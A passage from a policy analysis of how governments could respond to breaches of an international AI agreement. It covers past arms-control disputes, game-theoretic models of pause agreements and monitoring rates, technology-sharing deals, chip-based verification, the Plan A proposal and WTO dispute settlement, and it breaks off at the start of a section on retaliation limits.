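The law is less clear about states that the breach did not injure. Suppose China breaches a treaty with the United States alone, and the American government asks the Dutch to help. The Dutch government could refuse export licences for chipmaking machines as retorsion. Whether it could break one of its own obligations to China is disputed, and Article 54 leaves the matter open. When the Commission reviewed past cases, such as European trade sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands crisis of 1982, it found few of them and no clearly recognised right to take such measures. In 1998 the British government at first planned to give the twelve months' notice that its aviation agreement required before banning Yugoslav flights, then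 decided that Yugoslavia had forfeited the notice through its human rights record.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Some lawyers see the freeze as support for collective countermeasures, which are taken by states that the breach did not directly injure. Russia calls the freeze illegal. AI negotiators could avoid much of this argument by including the chip-producing states in the treaty, because under Article 42 every party counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all of them. A secret advance in AI could plausibly have that effect.

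### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. A radar deep inland could help run a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted an inland radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Construction had been under way for several years.

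Soviet officials said that the radar station was for tracking objects in space. But in a private note from December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. George Washington University has published the note.

The Reagan administration called the radar a violation but did not suspend the treaty. In July 1988 the president's advisers debated whether to declare a material breach. A staff paper attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1988) shows that most thought the radar met the definition, but no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. Opponents argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

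The United States withheld the next treaty instead. Its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), issued at the end of a review conference in August, said that the United States could conclude no new strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar. Halting construction would not be enough. The Americans also told the Soviet delegation exactly what dismantling would involve. This penalty was easy to reverse, since the United States could sign as soon as the radar was gone.

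The Soviet Union had offered in July to dismantle the station if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state that the whole station would be dismantled. A month later he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament and said that dismantling the radar would open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported. The two countries signed that agreement, START, in 1991.

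The American threat only partly explains why the Soviet Union returned to compliance. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon notes that Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power two years after the radar's discovery, wanted and needed a treaty to reduce strategic forces. Krepon also draws on a book by two former Soviet experts, who wrote that the military chose the inland site mainly because building in the far north would have cost too much. The Soviet Union therefore gave up an unfinished radar rather than a weapon it depended on. The United States could wait six years because the radar never operated, but it could not wait that long to resolve a dispute over a training run that takes ten months.

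### The INF Treaty, 2014–2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, Russia at first denied that the missile existed and later said that its range was legal.

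American officials eventually explained how they thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it allowed short-range tests from a mobile launcher. Russia did both with the same missile, and so developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. AI developers could try something similar by dividing a forbidden training run into parts that each stay under the cap.

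For more than three years the United States mostly protested. In March 2017 an American general confirmed that Russia had deployed the missile. That December, the Trump administration announced economic penalties on companies involved and began research on a missile of its own, which it could not flight-test without breaking the treaty. According to a timeline by NATO (2019), the allies said in July 2018 that Russia "appears to be" in violation, but did not back the American finding until 4 December.

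On 4 December 2018, the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia could still have saved the treaty in that time by destroying the prohibited missiles and their launchers, but the White House (2019) said that more than 30 meetings had failed to persuade it to comply. Russia suspended its obligations too, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

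The United States responded in kind by withholding its own compliance, and an AI treaty would probably rely on the same response. It failed because Russia did not value American compliance enough. Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty denied them missiles that neighbours such as China could build. Krepon suspects that the Russian military wanted to take back what Gorbachev had given away. In the terms of the repeated game, Russia may have preferred R to C, in which case the threat of a race could not deter it. American motives were also mixed, since Trump justified leaving partly by pointing to China's missiles, which Russian compliance would not have removed.

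In 2019 Russia promised that, even after the treaty ended, it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. It cancelled the promise in August 2025, citing American deployment plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The promise was of doubtful value from the start, since the White House said that Russia had already fielded several battalions of such missiles.

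### New START, 2023–2026

American lawyers answered Russia's breach of New START almost exactly as the International Law Commission recommends. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and required inspections and regular data exchanges. On 21 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would respect the numerical limits.

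The United States responded in steps. In March it stopped its twice-yearly exchange of data. From 1 June it also refused inspections on its territory and withheld both technical data from missile tests and daily notifications about its missiles and launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas, according to an Associated Press report in The Garden Island, *U.S. retaliates for Russia’s suspension of New START treaty* (2023).

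The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the Russian suspension "legally invalid", so the United States considered Russia still bound by the treaty and in breach of it. Officials described the American countermeasures as proportionate, reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States kept to the limits on warheads and launchers. It also continued to notify Russia before ballistic missile launches under a separate agreement, because without notice one side could have mistaken a test for an attack.

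Russia never resumed inspections or data exchanges. It had already decided that it could do without American data, so losing more of it did it little harm, and its quarrel with the United States was about Ukraine. The threat was weaker still because the treaty was due to expire in February 2026, so Russia stood to lose at most three years of information. The United States could have applied more pressure by threatening to exceed the warhead limits, but that would have put at risk the part of the treaty it most wanted to keep.

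New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia with no limit on their strategic weapons. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti recalled that Vladimir Putin had earlier offered to keep to the limits for a year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good"), the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

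Talks on a replacement had reportedly not begun by late September (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). That is a much weaker commitment than a limit of 1,550 warheads.

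### The Iran nuclear deal, 2018–2025

Under a 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. On 8 May 2018 the United States left the deal and began restoring its sanctions. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting some or all of its commitments.

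Iran waited a year and then reduced its compliance in stages. At first it announced a new step about every 60 days, to press the European governments to make up for the trade it was losing. Iranian officials said that they could reverse every step if sanctions relief returned. This was only partly true:

| Iran's step | When | What Iran could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the limit on its uranium stockpile | July 2019 | It could dilute or export the uranium |
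| Expanding work on advanced centrifuges | From September 2019 | It could remove the machines, but its engineers would keep the experience |
| Ending additional inspections | February 2021 | Inspectors could return, but could not fully reconstruct the period they had missed |
| Enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade | April 2021 | It could dilute the uranium, but not unlearn how to make it |

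The strategy failed. European governments could not protect their companies from American sanctions, and talks in 2021 and 2022 on restoring the deal collapsed. Meanwhile, Iran came much closer to being able to make a bomb. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said in February 2023 that Iran would need about 12 days to produce enough material for one, compared with about 12 months in 2018. Each step that Iran could not fully reverse made the old deal less valuable to the United States and reduced the incentive to return to it.

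The deal also contained a penalty, known as snapback, that no veto could stop. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the UN's earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council said it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned a month later. Iran did not return to compliance, and Russia and China rejected the sanctions as illegal.

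With snapback in an AI treaty, neither the United States nor China could veto sanctions, because they would return automatically. But both countries would first have to vote for a resolution that exposed them to those sanctions, and the Iranian case shows that they might still refuse to recognise the sanctions once they returned.

### What follows detection

In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the strategist Fred Iklé complained that arms control experts were thinking too much about how to catch violators and too little about what to do next. The prospect of discovery alone won't deter a government. It has to expect to lose more from the response than it would gain by cheating. Iklé doubted that democracies would always respond that strongly. The evidence might be ambiguous, rearming would be expensive, and leaders who had championed a treaty would be slow to admit that it had failed.

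Detection was not the main obstacle in any of the four cases. Russia announced its suspension of New START, and both the American exit from the Iran deal and most of Iran's later steps were public. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar six years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation, and accused Russia over the INF missile more than four years before suspending the treaty. For AI, the response window may be months, so the time governments take to decide what to do could matter more than the time they take to find a breach.

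Scholars disagree about whether punishment is usually the right response to a breach. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, governments that lack the means to comply, or changes that take time to absorb. Because sanctions are costly and rarely work, they prefer clearer rules, more openness, technical help and persuasion. For example, if an American start-up exceeded a compute cap because its engineers counted operations differently from the Chinese inspectors, a joint commission could settle the matter quickly, while retaliation would only do harm.

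In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a stronger threat. For example, if the earlier payoff from unanswered breakout rose from 3.2 to 5, the minimum weight on the future that sustains restraint would roughly double, from 0.32 to 0.63.

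Chayes and Chayes's explanations fit the four cases poorly. The Soviet military knew where it was building the radar and prepared a cover story. According to the United States, Russia designed its missile tests to hide a violation. China's growing missile force was a change in circumstances that made the INF Treaty less attractive, but Russia did not need help to comply with the treaty. Years of meetings alone resolved neither dispute. The radar dispute was resolved only after the United States attached consequences to noncompliance, and the INF dispute was not resolved even then.

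But the cases don't show that tougher punishment works either. American sanctions did far more damage to Iran than the loss of missile data did to Russia, and neither country returned to compliance. Only the Soviet Union did. It stood to gain a specific benefit, it knew what it had to do to get it, and the treaty was still in force. Iran had little reason to believe that compliance would bring lasting relief, because the United States had already reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying. A penalty seems to work best when the violator wants what the other side is withholding and believes it will get it by complying.

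Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and they are not a fair sample. Breaches become famous when diplomats fail to resolve them, so these four probably make management look less effective than it is. The general record of compliance has the opposite bias, because governments tend to sign limits they expect to keep. New START's limits, for instance, did not require drastic cuts from the United States or Russia.

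The same caution applies to AI. The United States and China would probably keep a promise not to start training runs that neither was planning, even without a threat of retaliation. A cap low enough to stop runs that their developers were about to begin would be a much deeper commitment, and good compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence that either government would keep to it.

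## Answering a breach by resuming AI development

The simplest response when one government breaks a compute cap is for the other to stop observing it too. The threat of a response in kind did not bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty, because Russia wanted its missile more than it wanted American restraint. Even two governments that both wanted a pause in AI development might find the threat hard to use. The responding government has to act before the violator is too far ahead, and it has to be willing to restart a race it stopped because the race was dangerous.

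### How much time a pause leaves

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from November, calculates how much time a government would have to respond to a breach. Its model has a leader and a follower six months behind; today the United States would be the leader and China the follower. The two agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The pause begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months from that point to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

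Suppose the follower secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause. Ideas that spread from the paused leader supply 81 per cent of its progress at first, and close about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. The response window is therefore 12 months, provided that the leader can restart as soon as it learns of the breach.

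Gan then models a single round of decisions, called a review block. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, findings arrive at random, averaging m per month. After a finding, the compliant country can restart development or keep waiting.

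The payoffs are those of the earlier table: 2.5 for mutual restraint (C), 3.2 for an unanswered breakout (T), 1.0 for a race (R) and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances (S). Gan derives them from assumed values, risks and costs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8, or 1.0. Gan calls these inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

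### How much monitoring is enough

A secret advance goes unnoticed for a whole window of w months with probability e^(−mw). In that case the violator gets T. Otherwise the other country restarts and the violator gets R. The gamble is worth no more than complying if

e^(−mw) × (T−R) ≤ C−R,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T−R)/(C−R)] / w.

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Dividing it by the 12-month window gives a minimum of about 0.032 findings per month. Monitors that slow would take 31 months on average to discover a breach and have about a 32 per cent chance of discovering it within the window.

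That is enough to deter because a violator has more to lose than to gain. It gets 0.7 more than it would by complying if nobody notices in time, and 1.5 less if somebody does. (The same 32 per cent appeared earlier as the minimum weight on the future, since both numbers measure how heavily the punishment has to count.)

The other limit on monitoring is its cost. If each country pays η for every unit of m, both will accept the agreement only if C − ηm is at least R, or

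m ≤ (C−R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so either country would accept at most about 0.056 findings per month. At the start of the pause, any rate between 0.032 and 0.056 would therefore deter a breach and be acceptable to both countries.

Monitoring that is good enough to deter a breakout could still fail to stop one. At the minimum rate, a government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. It might attempt one because it wanted to win more than the model assumes, or because it underrated the monitors. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. Even at the highest rate both would accept, it would succeed about half the time. An American president might not sign a pause that China could probably break successfully, even if China would be unwise to try.

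### Why the window shrinks

The follower stays six months behind for as long as both countries comply, but both keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows more slowly, doubles every year. A follower that breaks out after one year of the pause starts with the same models but twice the research capacity. After two years it has four times the capacity. It therefore catches up sooner, and the monitors have to work faster:

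| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1.0, the value of a race. This happens after month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Governments could still deter a breach then, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Anyone who compared only the two countries' best models would see no warning, because the gap between them would be the same as on the first day.

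Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The game covers one review block and leaves out later renewals, in which governments could reward or punish each other again. In the game, every finding is true and public, unlike the alarms in the earlier example of monthly reviews. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, as it does under the folk theorem.

Gan makes another assumption that is more important for policy, which is that the breach is decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But in the same model, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The shrinking window is dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for a cyberattack. If all that matters is building such AI first,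 American officials would have much more time than the table suggests.

### What moves the date

Each row below changes one part of the baseline:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
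| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| The two are equal in every way, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. Halving its cost sustains the agreement until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before it ends. A two-month delay, like the one in the earlier example when officials in Washington argued about what they had seen, would shorten the agreement by eight months.

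The agreement is also harder to sustain between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could not begin a pause at the baseline cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost. If the two countries were also equal in capability, a secret advance would put the violator ahead at once, and the outcome would depend on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement works, and if it takes 18 months, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

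These results bear on the dispute over distillation, which is one way ideas spread from the leader to the follower. In Gan's model, halving the rate of spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. American companies that block distillers may therefore be making a future pause easier to enforce, although Chinese officials are unlikely to see it that way.

Negotiators could also make the agreement last longer by including safety research in it. Gan supposes that the follower promises to match the leader's safety research while both comply. In the simulations, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The same proportional cut to the game's 10 per cent risk raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes less tempting, both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the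 agreement lasts six and a half months longer. Inspectors would have to check the safety research as well as the pause, and the gain would disappear if this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

### Whether a government would restart

All these dates depend on the leader restarting once it learns of a breach. By then the pause has failed, and the leader has to choose between racing, which is worth R, and waiting, which is worth S. Gan shows that racing is better if

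(1−p₂)χZ > (c−d) + (p₂−p₁)Y.

The left side is what the leader recovers, which is its share χ of strategic control (worth Z in total) multiplied by the chance of surviving a race. The right side is what it loses. Development costs c, while waiting costs d, and the risk of catastrophe rises from p₁ with one country racing to p₂ with two, which endangers everything else the leader values (Y). In the baseline the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the leader restarts.

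Resuming the race is the leader's better choice only by a small margin. If a race carried a risk of catastrophe above about 53 per cent instead of 40, and nothing else changed, the leader would do better to let the follower overtake it. The scenario behind the technical half of Gan's model puts the risk at 80 per cent if both countries race from the start. At that level the leader would not answer a breach. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it.

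The threat to resume development becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race more survivable, so something else would have to protect the pause until then. From that point, cooperation holds until month 10.4. If development at full speed carried a much lower risk of 25 per cent, the leader would be willing to restart from the first day, but the two countries would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would fail almost immediately.

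In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, a firm in a very dangerous race kept its promise even if it could hide a breach, because the danger itself deterred it. That works only if breaking out alone is dangerous too. With Gan's payoffs, a lone breakout stops being tempting once its risk exceeds 34 per cent. The worst case for an agreement is therefore one in which the violator thinks a breakout is fairly safe and the victim thinks a race would be deadly. Both sides could see it that way if the violator ran a small, careful secret project and the victim would have to rush to catch up.

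The governments most worried about AI would therefore have the most trouble making a threat to resume development credible. If American leaders had told voters that a race might kill everyone, Chinese officials would doubt that those leaders would start one over a single oversized training run. A threat of a smaller response would be easier to believe. Gan's leader can only wait or race, but a real government could train until it had matched the violator's run and then stop. This response would also fit the rule that a countermeasure should be proportionate and temporary.

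### Duties that a government should not suspend in kind

The same condition explains why it would be self-defeating for American developers to stop testing for biological risk in retaliation for Chinese developers stopping. Restarting a race can be worthwhile because it recovers some strategic control. Dropping the tests would recover almost none, so Chinese officials would have little reason to take a threat to drop them seriously.

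However, the United States could safely suspend some parts of an evaluation commitment. Under the example clause from the beginning, each government sends the other its test results thirty days before a release. American developers could keep testing while their government stopped sharing the results, or they could stop waiting the thirty days if Chinese developers were using the time to win customers. Withholding data did little harm to Russia under New START, but it might work better against China if Chinese officials had come to depend on American results to prepare for new models.

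Whether matching a breach of a deployment commitment helps depends on what the commitment restricts. If a Chinese developer published the weights of a model that could break into well-defended networks, publishing a similar American model would give criminals a second one. Limits on internal use are more like a compute cap. If Chinese developers used a forbidden model to speed up their research, American developers would fall behind, and lifting the same limit for them would let them catch up.

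Military AI is somewhere in between. A state whose rival had handed decisions over to AI might fear being too slow unless it did the same, but copying the rival would make accidents more likely on both sides. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, suggests that states would not always copy each other. A state that is behind waits to use the risky technology until it has caught up, if the two are only moderately hostile or it has little capability itself.

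### Paying the other side in technology

A government that can't credibly threaten to restart a race could instead offer the other side a benefit and threaten to withdraw it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops competing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both helps states with civilian nuclear power and inspects it.

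In the model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Neither knows which discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, an advance that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts its own research, or the leader stops sharing, both race from then on.

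The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for the research. Both have fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems.

Money would be simpler to transfer than technology, but the laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing. Regular payments have a subtler problem, because the leader moves further ahead while the laggard is paid not to race. Suppose the laggard would give up once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would stop paying at that point, since the laggard would no longer be a competitor. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing again at a gap of four, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying at three. The same reasoning applies to each smaller gap, so the deal unravels, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. Sharing technology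 avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race.

Stafford and Trager find cases in which only payments work and others in which both payments and technology sharing work. Technology sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away.

The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether there is a deal. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because it would probably win anyway. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two. This "Goldilocks effect" appears when ordinary AI advances are so valuable that even a distant laggard would keep racing. If they are worth less, a wide gap is not an obstacle, because a laggard far enough behind will either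 accept the deal or give up.

Higher stakes can also make a deal possible. In the same example, reducing the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 rules out a deal at any gap, because the leader then fears losing too little to share anything.

The deal can sometimes survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but for some parameter values it prefers not to, because it would have to pay for the research and risk an accident that revealed it. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on each of several fixed dates. That deal can collapse by bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing new to share from one that is cheating.

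Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft would only have barred other states from getting nuclear weapons. Those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about how far this was a trade, and some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons later.

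The comparison with AI is weakest on the most important point, which is rivalry. Most of the states that gave up nuclear weapons were not competing with the United States for world leadership, and some also received security guarantees. China would have to accept the United States reaching transformative AI first, and then trust the United States with the result. The paper is still a draft marked preliminary, and its page at the Centre for the Governance of AI lists no journal version. Its explanation of why payments unravel doesn't depend on its exact numbers, but its claim that a gap of a particular size is needed does depend on them.

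### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Both kinds of deal need a quick way to show that the other side is complying. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small secure processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what a chip had been computing or block forbidden jobs.

In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report. Each government knows that if it breaks the rules or stops reporting, the others will probably do the same, and this threat of withdrawal deters violations. The chips in a ruleset-based agreement enforce the rules themselves, and no government can change those rules without the others' cryptographic signatures.

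It might seem that chips that refuse forbidden jobs would make the stronger agreement, but Aarne and Petrie conclude that the one based on reporting is probably more stable. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of both losing and catastrophe at 0. A state then has no reason to break the agreement if

U × (1−p) × q < 1,

where U is the value of winning the race, p the risk of catastrophe in a race, and q the chance that the first to defect wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, the first to defect would need at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough.

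Chips that only report breaches keep q close to 50 per cent, because the other side can lift its own restrictions as soon as it sees one. If the chips instead block prohibited work, a state that secretly learned to unlock its own could race while its rival's chips were still locked.

In the model, losing the race is worth as little as catastrophe, so the victim of a breach always gains by racing. This leaves out the problem of whether the threat to resume development is credible. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. A victim with that preference might not resume, which would make the agreement weaker than their formula suggests.

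Another drawback of chips that only report is that, if the agreement broke down, both countries would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips that they could immediately turn to forbidden work. A quick response is more likely to deter a breach, but if it doesn't, both countries can race at full speed from the start.

### Plan A and the threat to destroy computing power

This danger is central to the debate over *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project is a research group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Plan A presents its recommendations as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the plan's *Executive summary*, the two countries declare their computing power and temporarily stop all new training runs. Training later resumes under rules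 that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000.

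Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the race would be about 25 times faster than without the deal, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040, so a secret project might win before anyone could respond.

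Gan's model describes an earlier stage of the same problem. Plan A includes a five-year pause beginning in 2035, more than three times as long as the baseline agreement lasts in the model. The comparison is a little unfair because computing power is expected to double only every one to three years by then under Plan A, compared with every six months in Gan's model. But the plan would also make China and the United States more equal, and in Gan's model near equals have the least time to respond. China would gain access to published American algorithms, and by 2040 it would hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power, compared with America's 35 per cent.

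Forethought instead objects that this levelling would put China in a stronger position to win if the deal failed. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that the United States could not remove this risk without weakening the deal, because the laggard's ability to resume the race deters the leader from cheating. The deal in their model at least keeps the gap constant, while Plan A nearly closes it.

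The plan replaces the threat to resume development with a threat to destroy data centres. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it would destroy the violator's data centres, depriving the violator of the computing power it needed to stay ahead.

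Carrying out a threat to destroy data centres would hurt the punisher far more than resuming training would. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centres in response, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent a quick recovery, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China might not end up in a better position, because American developers could copy their models elsewhere before the attack. Each country would also keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, and China's share of those is small. Forethought calculates that China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

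Forethought therefore doubts that either government would go through with it. One fix it suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could ruin both economies. Forethought prefers to stop adding computing power from the start and let software improve slowly, so that AI capabilities would jump less if the deal failed. Gan's response window would also shrink more slowly, since it shrinks as computing power grows.

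*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for offering nothing between talking and destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are meant to settle disputes without resorting to raw power. It also notes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, while the sign of a dangerous AI breakthrough might be disagreement among a panel of experts.

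The Plan A team replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo and invited proposals for a better one. Under the plan as it stands, if China had refused to ban the technique, the United States would have had to either accept that or destroy most of both countries' computing power.

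## How the trade regime authorises retaliation

The critique contrasted Plan A with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which puts many steps between a complaint and a penalty. The WTO's 166 members have agreed to limit tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers. The organisation has no police and cannot fine anyone. If a member loses a case and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to suspend concessions, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The winner enforces the ruling itself, as a government would under an AI treaty, but independent adjudicators decide whether there was a breach and how large the response may be.

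### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, in force since 1995, sets a deadline for almost every step:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint** | The complainant asks the other member for talks | 60 days |
| **Panel** | Three experts decide whether there was a breach | Normally six months, at most nine |
| **Appeal** | Three of the Appellate Body's seven members review the legal findings | Normally 60 days, at most 90 |
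| **Time to comply** | The loser changes its law or policy | Normally up to 15 months |
| **Request to retaliate** | The winner can ask for authorisation if the two sides have not agreed on compensation | From 20 days after the time to comply ends |
| **Arbitration** | If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it | Until 60 days after the time to comply ends |
| **Authorisation** | The members approve retaliation up to that amount | At the winner's request |

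A case that used all these periods would take about two and a half years, but most of the cases below took far longer. If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has complied, another panel has to decide.

The losing country in a WTO dispute cannot veto the result. Members adopt a ruling, and later authorise retaliation, unless they all agree not to, and the winner is unlikely to agree to that. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the arrangement that the WTO replaced, the loser could block a ruling by objecting. In almost fifty years, GATT members authorised retaliation once, by the Netherlands against the United States, and the Dutch never used it.

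### How much, where and for how long

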